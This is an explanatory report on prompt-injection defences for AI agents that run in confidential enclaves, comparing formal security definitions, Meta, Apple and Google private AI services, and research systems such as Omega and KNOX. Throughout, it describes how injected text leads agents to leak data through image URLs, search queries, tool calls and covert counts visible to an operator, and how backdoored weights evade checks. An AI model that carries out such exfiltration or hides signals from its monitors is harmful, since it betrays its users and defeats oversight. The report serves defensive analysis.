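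**Relative integrity** applies the same idea to what the agent does. Dongol records each run's trusted inputs and effects, such as payments and deletions, in order. If the attacker's text can change this record, the reference agent must be able to produce the changed record from the same trusted inputs, perhaps after reading different untrusted text. In his example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice says.

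| What the invoice contains | Relative integrity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bill | Holds | The reference agent makes the same payment |
| An instruction to change the payee to Mallory | Holds | An invoice naming Mallory as payee has the same effect |
| An instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well | Fails | The reference agent never pays twice |
| An instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards | Fails | The reference agent never deletes anything in this task |

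The user still loses her money if the invoice names Mallory as the payee. Under Dongol's definition, the plan causes that loss because it pays whoever the invoice names. The remedy is to change the plan or add a rule that permits payments only to known billers.

EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, keeps relative integrity but fails relative security. It fails relative security because Copilot, given the same hostile email, requests images from different web addresses depending on the user's data, so an attacker who sees the requests can tell the data apart. The reference agent, given that email, requests the same image whatever the user's data is. EchoLeak keeps relative integrity because the reference agent also requests images, and would have made the same request as Copilot if an honest email had contained an image with the address Copilot requested. A safeguard that looked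 only for unusual kinds of action would therefore have missed EchoLeak.

An agent can satisfy both relative security and relative integrity and still be unsafe. In Dongol's example, a support desk sends out order details if a quarantined model decides that a customer's email contains the right credential. An attacker who doesn't know the credential persuades the model to accept the email anyway. Relative security holds because the reference agent already lets people test guesses, and relative integrity holds because an honest customer would get the same reply. The agent is unsafe because the attacker can use the same email for every customer, while an honest email works only for the customer whose credential it contains.

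**Relative robustness** closes this gap by requiring the same runs of the reference agent to reproduce both the leak and the effects. The support desk fails this test, but it would pass if ordinary code compared the credentials. The weakness is realistic. In Tensor Trust, an online game in which players guard accounts with prompts, a single input broke 43 of the 77 suitable defences that players tried it on.

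Dongol applied the three tests to small models of common defences:

| Defence | Security | Integrity | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lock tools after the untrusted text and the secret | No | No | No |
| Permit one exact web address | Yes | No | No |
| Two models, no labels | No | Yes | No |
| Two models with labels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
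| User approves the tool | No | No | No |
| User approves the exact call | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No | No |

Allowing the agent to visit only one exact address prevents a leak because the agent cannot add data to the address, but it may still visit the address when nobody asked it to. In a design with two models and no labels, hostile text can make the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in an answer that the plan was already going to send. Adding labels blocks that answer, but also blocks the reply the model would have given without the hostile text.

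### What the proofs assume

Dongol checked these verdicts in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof. The proofs are about simplified models of agents, and they apply to a real agent only if its software meets several conditions:

- Trusted code runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change a step.
- Every tool call and every piece of untrusted text passes through the monitor first.
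- The attacker cannot see refused calls or the agent's internal steps. Showing the user an answer must have no outside effect, such as loading an image.
- A new session erases everything the model kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to any source that the system treats as trusted.

The main theorem about fences also assumes that each hostile instruction causes a single tool call, and that the model follows these instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model whose timing depends on a secret.

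The theory excludes agents that choose every step as they go, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. This rules out the email assistant as first described, which reads a message and then decides what to do. The theory also excludes tools whose replies depend on the query, such as a search engine that the attacker runs.

### Gaps that remain

Labels can be wrong. If a calendar accepts invitations from outsiders, a stranger can write in it, so labelling it trusted because it seems to be the user's own data would let hostile text into a trusted context. FIDES and CaMeL also assume that the tools are honest, so a poisoned tool description gets the same trust as a genuine one.

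Some requests require the assistant to act on instructions in outside text, such as when a user asks it to complete the tasks in an email. CaMeL cannot change its plan in response to what a tool returns. FIDES can, but it then needs approval for most of the important actions. Ma and colleagues found that filters were also weakest on these requests.

Information can still leak through small channels even when the labels are right. FIDES tracks data that the agent copies or summarises, but not what someone could infer from the order of its tool calls. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid almost every visible action after the agent had read a secret. Yes-or-no answers from a quarantined model can also leak information. If a policy lets a hundred of them influence what outsiders can see, together they can carry a hundred bits, which is enough for many passwords.

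By default, FIDES checks its rules before tool calls and treats the answer on the user's screen as harmless. EchoLeak leaked data through such an answer. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can apply the checks to answers too, and an assistant whose answers can load images would need them.

Poisoned weights are harder to contain. FIDES and CaMeL both trust the planning model. Hiding the stranger's email from that model protects it from a trigger in the email, but a backdoor could also respond to a phrase in the user's own request. The model would then choose a harmful action in a context labelled trusted, and the trusted-action rule would allow it. A rule that also checked who may read the data could still block some leaks. Ryoan avoids the problem by trusting no part of the program it confines, which is possible because that program never needs to write to anyone else.

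## How do private AI services in use today handle manipulated models?

Few people will run their own email assistant in a rented confidential virtual machine (CVM). They are more likely to use enclaves through their phones. Meta, Apple and Google all process private messages or other personal data on protected servers, and all promise that the company itself cannot read the data. Those promises do not cover what a stranger could steal by misleading the model. That depends on which text the model reads and what the service lets it send out, and the three companies publish very different amounts about both.

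### WhatsApp's threat table

Meta's Private Processing runs WhatsApp's optional AI features in CVMs. For both summaries of unread messages and writing suggestions, the model reads chat text and returns an answer to the user's phone. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (2026) describes a planned feature called Side Chat, which will let a user ask Meta AI for private help inside a conversation, with that conversation as context.

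Meta's white paper on Private Processing, updated on 20 October 2026, covers three kinds of attacker: insiders, suppliers with access to parts of the infrastructure, and users who target other users. In the threat table's row on prompt injection, Meta accepts that outsiders could attack a user whose context contains untrusted text, and that in some uses this could let them steal messages. Meta responds that features built on Private Processing "do not share any data with anyone else", so injection exposes nothing to outside parties.

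Meta relies here on an action limit, which is that data has no way out, and doesn't claim that the model will resist manipulation. This works against theft for summaries because only the user's phone receives the answer. A hostile message could still distort the summary, but the table covers only theft. The protection also depends on the app never fetching an address contained in an answer, because data escaped through such a fetch in EchoLeak.

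Other parts of the design limit how data can leave the CVM. Meta removed the CVM's ordinary network interfaces, so traffic passes through a few controlled paths. Text logs can leave only if they match patterns that engineers have approved as free of user data. The filters are part of the attested software, so an insider cannot loosen them undetected. The Trail of Bits audit did not cover injection, so the main evidence on this point is Meta's own account.

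### Web search from inside the enclave

Six pages after the threat table, the white paper describes a way out. A model knows nothing that happened after its training, so it needs the web for today's news or a sports score. Web search works as follows:

1. A model in the enclave decides that the prompt needs current information and writes a query, using the prompt and relevant parts of the conversation.
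2. The enclave sends the query in plaintext to Meta's ordinary servers.
3. Those servers pass it to an outside search engine.
4. The results return to the enclave, and the model uses them in its answer.

Meta limits each query to 100 characters and allows at most five queries per prompt. It says the five-query limit is meant to reduce the risk from prompt injection and from unexpected behaviour by the model that plans the searches. In this part of the paper, Meta therefore treats injection as a danger to the data.

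Read literally, the two passages conflict, because a feature that sends a query to Meta and a search company shares data with both. The table's statement is true of summaries and writing suggestions that don't use the web. It may also be true of search if "outside parties" means only the stranger who wrote the hostile text. That stranger would need some other way to see the query, because it goes to Meta and the search engine, and Meta describes no step in which the model opens an address it chose, as the agent did in ShadowLeak.

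The statement is hardest to defend when the attacker is someone the enclave is supposed to exclude. Meta's central promise is that using Private Processing gives nobody else access to a user's messages, not even Meta or WhatsApp. But a manipulated model could put part of a message into a query, which Meta's own servers would receive unencrypted. An insider with access to that traffic could read that part of the message without breaking the enclave.

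With search, the service also meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. The conversation is private, the queries leave the enclave, and the search results are text written by strangers. Side Chat would add other people's messages to that untrusted text. The servers keep nothing between requests, but the phone resends the conversation history each time, so a hostile message can also affect later prompts. Each of those prompts allows another five queries.

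### How much five queries can carry

The two limits put a ceiling on what the text of the queries can reveal. Suppose each character is one of the 95 printable symbols in ASCII, the basic English character set, counting the space. A string of *n* characters from an alphabet of *k* symbols can take *k*<sup>*n*</sup> forms, so it carries at most *n* log<sub>2</sub> *k* bits. Five full queries contain 500 characters:

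500 × log<sub>2</sub> 95 ≈ 3,285 bits ≈ 411 bytes

Including shorter queries adds less than one bit. A 16-digit number, such as a payment card number, needs only 16 × log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 53 bits, and the ceiling is about 62 times higher.

Meta gives its limit in characters without saying which characters are allowed, so the most a query can carry depends on the alphabet assumed. If queries may contain any of the more than 150,000 characters in Unicode, the maximum rises to about 8,600 bits. If Meta's code accepted only lower-case letters, digits and spaces, the maximum would fall to about 2,600 bits, still far more than it takes to encode a card number. A query that reads like an ordinary search carries much less than any of these figures, because ordinary language is predictable.

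The limits therefore protect well against bulk theft but poorly against the leak of short secrets. Leaking an uncompressed 10-kilobyte bank letter at 411 bytes per prompt would take at least 25 prompts, all sent by the user, but a password, a diagnosis or a home address fits into a single query. The calculation covers only the text of the queries, not what an observer could infer from their number or timing. It also does not estimate how often a model would obey a hostile instruction.

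### Unlinked queries and visible search terms

Meta does not attach the user's identity to a query, so someone who reads a search for a drug's side effects doesn't learn who is taking it. This protection is weaker when the query's wording identifies the user, and a manipulated model could put both her name and her diagnosis in the query. A model that nobody has attacked could also include too much personal information, as in the earlier example of a search for a medical specialist.

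The user can see the exact text of each query in the app, along with the sources the model used. She can also export the queries in a transparency report, though these reports are off by default in WhatsApp. By the time she sees a query, Meta and the search engine already have it, so the display can help her detect a leak but not prevent one. EchoLeak's victims would have had no such record. Most users will rarely check their queries, but an attack on thousands of people would probably reach someone who does.

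Showing the user each query before sending it would let her approve the exact call, and this kind of approval passed all three of Dongol's tests. It would also interrupt her whenever she asked about the news.

Meta also designs the model and its prompts to include as little information as possible in a query. This safeguard depends on the model, so hostile text can interfere with it directly. Outsiders cannot inspect it because Meta keeps the models and system prompts private. But Meta releases the service's program code to eligible researchers, who could check the limits on the length and number of queries if the code enforces them.

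Users can turn off web search. The model then answers only from its training, which removes this conflict with the threat table.

### Apple's servers and Google's

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for its phones and computers. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the service would also run in Google's data centres, on Nvidia graphics processors and Intel processors with TDX. The extension is for the heaviest work, including agents that use tools.

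Apple adds protections that ordinary CVM customers lack. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, it requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent vendors. A report forged with one vendor's stolen key, which TEE.fail made possible, would not be enough. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the fleet.

Apple states five requirements for PCC: it keeps no data after a request, it enforces its guarantees technically, administrators have no privileged access to running servers, attackers cannot single out a user, and outsiders can verify the software. All five concern who can reach the data and which software runs, so an email that misleads the model would not violate any of them. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* makes the same point about encryption, which cannot stop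 Siri from misusing access it already has.

### Apple's defences against injection

Apple deals with injection separately, mostly in software on the device. In *Secure your app*, a 2026 talk for developers, two Apple engineers call injection an active research area and describe defences, some of which Apple used in designing the new Siri. They distinguish two effects of an attack. In data poisoning, hostile text changes the details of an action the user wanted, such as the recipient of a message meant for the user's mother. In action poisoning, it changes the action itself. For example, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the model ends up opening a web page whose address contains the email's text.

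The engineers advise developers to start with deterministic safeguards, because these are easier to audit, and then add probabilistic ones such as spotlighting. Developers who build their own agents can add a short piece of code that runs after the model proposes a tool call and before the tool starts. If that code returns an error, the tool never runs.

Siri acts through functions that apps provide. Before running one, the system combines a fixed risk rating for that kind of action with the current state of the device. Deleting data, sending it out and changing shared content count as risky. If the combined risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm, and the function does not run if she declines.

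The current state matters even for an action that looks as harmless as setting a kitchen timer. A timer can have a text label, which the model writes. Hostile text could make the model store an instruction in that label, and a later request to list the timers would bring the instruction into a new context. If Siri never asked the user to confirm timer actions, it would miss this attack. Apple keeps the ratings internal, so outsiders can't tell in advance when Siri will ask.

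The division of labour between phone and server also helps. At Apple's *Privacy and Security* group lab (2026), a question session for developers, engineers explained that when the model in PCC needs more personal data during a task, the request returns to the device, where the usual permission prompts still apply. Siri's cloud model therefore has to request this data from the phone, and an administrator in Google's data centre cannot switch off the phone's checks. The email assistant described earlier, by contrast, keeps its credentials and tools in the enclave with the model. If a developer sends a user's data to another company's model rather than to PCC, PCC's guarantees do not apply.

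### Whether Siri reaches the open web

Apple states that its AI features can use a service called Search to get current information. Apple's *Search & Privacy*, dated 26 October 2026, adds that when Siri needs the web, the device may send Apple all or part of the user's request, which Apple may store. Apple does not link these searches to the user's account, but it may use them to improve its search models.

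Neither page describes a model in PCC browsing to arbitrary addresses. They also don't give a limit on the length or number of searches, or mention showing the user the exact words sent, so the calculation for WhatsApp can't be repeated here. An action on the phone could reach further than Search does, since Apple's example of action poisoning involves a web address that the attacker chose.

Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying in June that users' requests are "never stored" and "never accessible to anyone". His statement matches Apple's description of PCC but not the page on Search. Apple says that PCC keeps no content, but that the company may record a request's approximate size, its duration and the feature involved. A similar mismatch existed before the new Siri. CyberScoop (2025) reported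 the security firm Lumia's finding that Siri sent dictated WhatsApp messages to Apple servers outside PCC, even when the task did not require it.

Apple uses private information retrieval for some lookups. This cryptographic method lets a device fetch a database entry without revealing which one. If a manipulated model put a secret into such a lookup, Apple could not read the secret. The method works on a database that Apple hosts, such as its collection of ready-made images, but not on the open web.

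### An independent look at Apple's system

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (WiSec 2026), Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues reverse-engineered the software that connects Macs and iPhones to PCC. The devices followed Apple's published protocol, and the model's answers did not depend on earlier requests, which is consistent with PCC storing nothing. The experiments ended in March, so they don't cover the servers in Google's data centres.

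The weaknesses they found were in the tokens that let Apple limit use of the service without knowing who is using it. Each device receives a long-lived token and exchanges it for batches of single-use tokens, using one for each request.

- A "single-use" token worked between two and five times.
- Apple's documentation said the servers checked that the two tokens belonged together, but they accepted tokens from different devices.
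- The servers did not check the signature on the long-lived token.
- An extra value stored with each single-use token allows requests from one device to be linked. Apple reduces this risk by giving the necessary pieces only to the server that handles the request.

Dittmar and colleagues reported everything to Apple, which clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

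None of these flaws would give a stranger the bank's letter, and the researchers did not test indirect injection. The flaws matter here because they affect how well Apple can control abuse. After switching off security features on their own Mac, the researchers built a chat program that could send PCC any prompt, and made more than 40,000 requests. An attacker with similar access could try out hostile texts on the model, and Apple could not see those texts because of PCC's privacy rules. Rate limits would slow the attacker, since one long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day. Apple includes that token in every request so that it can later block abusers, but the missing signature check could help them avoid the block.

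### Google's Private AI Compute

Google's equivalent service runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The servers that handle requests use AMD enclaves, while the models run on Google's AI chips, in a locked-down system that Google considers comparable to an enclave. In *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google promises that no user data leaves the protected environment "without explicit user intent or action". By default, the service's rules block anything sensitive from leaving through logs, monitoring or crash reports.

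Google lists misuse by insiders, accidental exposure and exploited software flaws as threats, but not prompt injection. The promise about user intent would also be hard to apply to an agent. A user who asks an assistant to deal with her new mail has taken an explicit action, and a manipulated model could forward the bank's letter in the process. Google does not explain how the system would detect that she never intended this.

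In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) reviewed the service for Google. The ten consultants, from the security firm NCC Group, spent 100 person-days on the review, including time on the lists that control outbound connections. A separate component filters the model's answers, mainly for violations of Google's policies and for copyrighted text. The consultants concluded that users are well protected from malicious insiders, and that user data could reach outsiders only if Google as a whole chose to allow it. That conclusion fits a service that returns each answer to the user's phone, but it would not carry over to an agent that can write to strangers, because a hostile email could get the agent to send out user data without Google's involvement.

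| Service | Published position on injection | What leaves the protected servers | Published limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Private Processing | Exposes no data to outside parties | Answers; search queries to Meta and a search engine | Five queries of 100 characters per prompt; search can be turned off |
| Apple PCC with Siri | Active research area; several defences | Answers and requests for more data, to the user's device | Confirmation of risky actions; no stated limit on web searches |
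| Google Private AI Compute | None in its technical brief | Answers to the user's device | Nothing leaves without user intent or action |

### The objection from privacy advocates

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, give the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group. End-to-end encryption mathematically guarantees that a messaging company cannot read its users' messages to each other. Portnoy and Klosowski argue that AI features make that guarantee less clear. They are less concerned when the phone does all the computing, and they question whether enclaves solve the problem when a company's server does it. EFF wants AI built into a device to stay out of encrypted conversations unless the user opts in, and wants an accessible way to turn its access off.

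In a related post, *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg calls the foundations of confidential computing shaky against an adversary as powerful as Meta and recommends that anyone who wants AI in a chat run it locally.

The hardware attacks of 2025 and 2026 support this distrust of the host. Running the model on the phone would remove the need to trust a host, but a stranger's message could mislead a local model just as easily, and a local model with web search would still send queries off the phone. EFF's demand for consent does more against injection, because a model can't leak a conversation it has no access to. Consent is harder in a group, where one member's request can give the model everyone's messages. WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting lets people keep a chat's messages out of AI features.

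The companies compare their services with ordinary cloud AI, where the provider can read every prompt. Meta says it aims to improve protection where end-to-end encryption is impossible and phones are not powerful enough. Apple emphasises that anyone can download the software its servers run, test it on a Mac and see when it changes, so users need not rely on the company's word. Anderson and colleagues knew of no commercially reasonable protection that Google had failed to adopt.

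This is a strong defence against a curious employee or a thief looking for stored conversations. These services also give a stranger fewer ways to attack than Microsoft 365 Copilot did at the time of EchoLeak, because many of their features only return an answer to the user's own device. That advantage depends on the model being allowed to do little, so it shrinks as the companies add tools. Web search already gives WhatsApp's model a limited way to send data out, and Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres partly to run agents that use tools.

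## How can enclaves and behaviour-level safeguards be combined?

An action limit is ordinary code, so on a rented machine without an enclave, a rogue administrator could quietly add an address to the email assistant's list of permitted recipients. An enclave protects the list from the administrator. It does not check the content of permitted outbound traffic, and the list helps cover that gap by limiting who the assistant can email.

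This works only if the agent cannot tamper with the rules either. By default, the hardware protects a confidential virtual machine (CVM) as a whole, and only the CVM's own operating system separates the programs inside it. Many agents write and run code, so a manipulated agent could attack the program that checks it. Jin and colleagues, whose system proves that a guardrail ran, warn that the developer's agent might bypass the guardrail by running commands in the enclave that the two share. They suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code. An agent that has to run code needs a stronger barrier between it and the guardrail.

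### Omega's three privilege levels

Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, use the processor itself as that barrier. Their system, Omega, runs many agents in one CVM on an AMD processor with an Nvidia H100. AMD's processors can divide a CVM into privilege levels, and the table that records who owns each page of memory also records which levels may use it. Omega has three:

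- Level 0, the most privileged, holds a small monitor that measures the software loaded after it and sets the other levels' permissions.
- Level 1 holds the platform that controls the network, storage and graphics processor (GPU), and an orchestrator that starts the agents and runs the policy engine.
- Level 2 holds the agents and the program that runs the language model, each in its own sandbox.

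An Omega agent has no direct access to the network or the disk. To call a tool, it passes a message up to level 1, where the policy engine reads the tool's name and arguments and either forwards the call or returns an error. The agent cannot inspect or alter the engine. Ryoan also put a sandbox inside an enclave, but it cut the program off once the program had read private data. An Omega agent can keep using tools after that point, so Omega relies more on its policy.

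An Omega policy lists what an agent may do, and the engine blocks everything else. A rule can name a server and a function, restrict an argument, cap the number of calls, or require the user's permission. In one example, a malicious agent tries to plant a backdoor in a script that the user's computer runs whenever she opens a terminal. A rule restricting file paths or the text the agent may write blocks the attempt.

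None of the conditions in Omega's published list refers to where a value came from. A policy can therefore restrict mail to known addresses, but it cannot directly allow the accountant to receive the bank's letter while barring the plumber from receiving it. Omega would need to add information flow control labels to support such a rule.

### What the user can verify

Omega attests its software in stages. When the user first connects, her device checks the hardware-signed report on the CVM, the GPU's report and the measurements of the platform software. After that, each result comes with a smaller report that adds hashes of the agent's code, the model, any adapter (a small file of extra weights that customises a model), the policies, her input and the result. Omega does not need to measure the platform again for each result.

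Bodea and colleagues modelled this exchange in Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols. They proved that if the user accepts the final report, a genuine Omega instance computed the result with the configuration she requested. The proof is about the protocol, so it does not cover what the agent sent through its tools while producing that result.

She can use the log for that. Level 1 records every launch, model call, tool call and policy decision, and encrypts the entries before storing them. Each entry carries a number from a counter that only goes up, so a host that restores an older copy of the log can be detected. The user receives the relevant entries with her result. If the stranger's email had made the assistant try to forward the bank's letter and the policy had refused the call, she would see the refusal there. If the policy had permitted the call, she would see that too,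 but only after the letter had been sent.

### Omega's test results

Bodea and colleagues ran their tests on an adapted version of MCPSecBench, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They grouped the attacks into five scenarios: stealing data, repeating a purchase, reading forbidden files, using privileged tools, and altering a planned action such as a payment. Each scenario had 20 user prompts and used mock tools that recorded whether the agent had misused them. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT OSS 120B, the attacks succeeded 90% to 100% of the time without a policy and never succeeded with one.

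The zero shows only that the engine enforces a rule when somebody has foreseen the need for it, because Bodea and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the policies that stop them. For altered payments, the policy only asks the user to confirm, and the zero holds only if she refuses. They also left out tool poisoning because they think Omega prevents it by design. The prototype had neither the privilege levels nor the measured start-up, so the benchmark tested the policy engine as ordinary code, which would presumably have done as well on an unprotected server.

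They also measured how often the agent made the correct tool call, which shows how much damage hostile text does even when the theft fails:

| Model | No hostile text | Hostile text, no policy | Hostile text, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

The policy helps a little because the error message lets the model try something else. But hostile text still ruined most of the smallest model's work. An attacker who cannot steal the user's mail may still be able to stop her assistant from working.

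Omega's overhead is modest. Checking a tool call takes about 40 milliseconds, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model's response. Attesting the platform takes 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, though Omega can reuse most of these measurements. Each step of a task took 7% longer on average than on ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than in containers, which are lighter because they share one operating system. Giving every agent its own CVM would be slower still, since each takes about 18 seconds to start, and would limit a host to about 500 agents. Bodea and colleagues estimate that switching between privilege levels would add at most 0.03% to task time.

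### When a validated component misbehaves

Omega treats models, adapters and tools as untrusted until it has validated them. After that, Bodea and colleagues assume that each one "behaves according to its attested measurement" and do not defend against it being compromised later. This is a broad assumption, because a measurement only identifies software and does not establish how it will behave.

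If a model obeys instructions in a stranger's email, the policy engine still checks the resulting tool calls. Bodea and colleagues list attestation as Omega's answer to backdoored models, but it only detects whether a model was swapped after the provider registered it. If the weights were poisoned before registration, the policy is the only safeguard.

A fault in level 1 would be worse because that level contains the rules. In the prototype, it consists of Linux and a Python program, which leaves plenty of room for mistakes that measurement cannot reveal. *Agenra* (2026) describes a monitor whose core functions have machine-checked proofs, which make errors in those functions much less likely. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies for that core, and the monitor can enforce only rules that someone has written down.

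Tool servers raise a different problem, because they can change after passing a check. An operator might roll a server back to a vulnerable version or quietly forward requests to another company. *ACLE-MCP* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeats the check for each important call. A verifier examines the server and signs its findings. A separate service combines them with the client's ordinary login authorization and issues a short-lived permit that names the software, the tool and the allowed arguments. A gate in front of the tool accepts the call only if everything matches the permit.

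In the simulation, checking the server only at connection time blocked none of six kinds of misuse. The full system blocked all six and added about 3 milliseconds to the slower calls. When the gate accepted only checks less than 50 milliseconds old, it caught every modelled case in which the server changed between the check and the call. With a 500-millisecond limit it caught 60% of these cases, and with a five-second limit it caught none. These thresholds depend on the simulated delays, but the results show why a single check at the start of a session is weak evidence about a call made later.

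Ding and colleagues leave prompt injection out of their threat model, so a mailbox server that has passed its check can still deliver a stranger's email containing an injection. A more basic obstacle, according to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), is that public MCP servers do not yet publish attestation documents, so for now a client has to rely on a locally signed list.

### Separate enclaves, signed messages and watched processes

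Other designs isolate different components. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi et al., 2026) runs the agent program, the model and each outside app in its own CVM on the user's device. The CVMs exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system cannot read. This mostly protects the companies from one another, since the model's owner can keep the weights from the agent's developer, and an app's credentials can be kept from both.

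No chip on sale supported this Arm technology at the time, so the experiments used a prototype board. Responses took at most about 5% longer than with ordinary processes. The experiments measured speed and did not cover injection. For the email assistant, the separation would keep the mailbox password out of the model's reach, but the model could still use the mail app to send the bank's letter. The connection between the two CVMs would be a good place for a policy check.

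AttestMCP, the extension proposed in *Breaking the Protocol*, adds signed certificates to tool servers and controls the flow of data between them. It works with signatures alone and needs no special hardware, although Forough and colleagues list it as backed by enclaves. It reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios. Most of the attacks that still succeeded were injections in content that a legitimate server had fetched, and signatures cannot detect these injections.

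The largest reduction was in attacks that use one server's output to misuse another server, from 61.3% to 8.7%. However, in the paper's separate comparison of isolation settings, 8.7% is the rate under a ban on all data flows between servers, and agents completed only 61.8% of their tasks under that ban. AttestMCP by default asks the user about each flow, which in the same comparison let 31.7% of attacks through and kept task completion at 87.4%. Even that result depends on users reading the prompts carefully.

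The monitor in *Attestation is All You Need* is part of AEGIS, a design for supercomputers. The operating system on each machine reports the agent's actions to a central verifier, which holds a signed profile of the task. The verifier also compares agents with each other, because one agent could leave stolen data in a shared folder for another to send out. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job, withdraws its access to files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

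In tests on real hardware, AEGIS detected all four attacks, but only after a median leak of between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack. That is trivial for a genomics dataset but more than enough to expose a password. AEGIS also relies on the operating system of the machine that runs the agent being trustworthy. A supercomputing centre can accept this because it owns the machine, but a cloud customer who doesn't want to trust the host cannot. If she moved the agent into a CVM, the host's operating system would no longer have access to most of the events that AEGIS needs, so the monitoring would have to move into the CVM too.

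### Proving that a check took place

AEGIS uses the term "behavioural attestation" for signed evidence of what an agent did. If that evidence is produced inside an enclave, it can convince someone who trusts neither the host nor the developer.

The simplest way to combine them is to have the enclave prove that a guardrail ran, as Jin and colleagues did. The signature takes about a tenth of a second, but running in the enclave made responses 25% to 38% slower, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as one that would suffice without an enclave. In their tests, outside companies ran both the agent's model and the guardrail's models. The enclave could prove that its code had made the calls, but the text left the enclave to be processed, and the user had to trust those companies to run the right model. Jin and colleagues did not aim to keep conversations secret, but a service that advertises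 both privacy and an attested guardrail would have to run the guardrail's model inside the protected system too. It would also have to tolerate false alarms, since 41% of the texts that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe in their test were harmless.

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) goes further and records whether each action passed its checks, a record intended for regulators. The EU's AI Act provides for "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which a company tests an AI system before release. The regulator wants to verify the company's results, but the company does not want to hand over its weights.

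KNOX runs the agent in an Intel confidential virtual machine (CVM) with an H100 GPU. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a planning model turns the user's prompt into an ordered list of expected tool calls. A monitor allows a call only if its tool, arguments and position match the list. A second language model classifies whether each disclosure complies with European privacy law or American health-privacy law. Duddu and colleagues can measure the second model's accuracy but cannot prove it.

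The monitor adds every action and verdict to a chain of hashes. If *m*<sub>i</sub> is the hash of entry *i* and *seq*<sub>i</sub> its position, the chain's value after that entry is

*c*<sub>i</sub> = H(*c*<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ *seq*<sub>i</sub> ‖ *m*<sub>i</sub>)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins values end to end. Each value depends on all the entries before it, so removing, reordering or changing one entry changes the final value. The enclave signs that final value, and any regulator can recompute it from the record.

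KNOX also installs filters that stop the agent's process from making system calls (requests to the operating system) that the task does not need. Intel's hardware report covers the CVM's start-up software but does not directly cover these filters. A verifier can therefore see which filters the policy required, but cannot confirm from the hardware report alone that KNOX installed them. Duddu and colleagues describe a fix but leave it for future work.

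Matching calls to an exact plan works well in a test, where a regulator may learn enough from the share of actions the monitor blocked. It works less well for the email assistant, because the replies depend on mail that nobody has read when the plan is made.

| Design | Enclave | What restricts the agent | What the tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega | One CVM with three levels | Policy engine outside the agent's reach | Policies, speed; privilege levels missing |
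| AgenTEE | One CVM per component | Separation only | Speed |
| AttestMCP | None | Signatures, user consent for flows between servers | 847 attack scenarios |
| AEGIS | None | Monitoring and containment by the machine's owner | Four attacks, speed |
| KNOX | One CVM with a protected GPU | Exact plan, system-call filters, a model as judge | Injection, system calls, legal compliance, speed |

### Privacy against oversight

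Encrypted traffic limits a host's ability to detect leaks even without an enclave. In the comparison of AEGIS with other defences, network leak detection caught two of the four attacks. An enclave also hides the agent's memory and files from the host. The host sees an encrypted connection to the same mail provider whether the agent is forwarding the bank's letter to a stranger or sending a recipe to a friend.

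A provider that keeps no data after finishing a request has no records to search after an attack. If the same hostile email reached a thousand users, each user would have at most the evidence from their own case.

Keeping logs exposes the private data that the enclave was meant to protect. A log detailed enough to explain how a letter was stolen probably contains the letter, as one of the tool call's arguments. KNOX hides the model's weights from regulators, but regulators need the recorded actions to recompute the hashes. Sharing those records is harmless when the test data is invented, but would be intrusive with a real mailbox.

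One compromise is to encrypt the log with a key that only the user's phone holds. If she suspects a theft, she can decrypt the relevant part and give it to an investigator, who can use the signed hashes to check that she has not altered it. This works only if she suspects something, and although Omega's refused calls would give her a reason to look, a leak through a permitted call might not.

The provider could also receive totals, such as the number of calls that the policy engine refused that day. A sudden rise across many users would reveal a campaign without revealing anyone's mail. But totals can also leak data. If the operator sees a daily figure between 0 and 100 for each user, a manipulated model can choose that figure by making more or fewer forbidden calls, passing on log<sub>2</sub> 101 ≈ 6.7 bits a day. An operator who had also sent the hostile email could collect those bits.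 This is much harder if the enclave adds up the figures of many users and releases only the sum.

A third possibility is to put the provider's leak detector in the enclave. The user could verify its code through attestation, and it could block known attacks immediately. But the detector needs frequent updates, each of which changes the code she has to trust, and a program that reports matching messages to the provider could just as easily search for political opinions. Publishing the search rules would expose such misuse, but it would also show attackers what to avoid.

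### Where to put the checks

A check inside the enclave can read everything in plain text and stop a call before any data leaves. The user can verify the check through attestation, and the host cannot switch it off. But it has to share a machine with the agent, and it adds to the trusted computing base (TCB).

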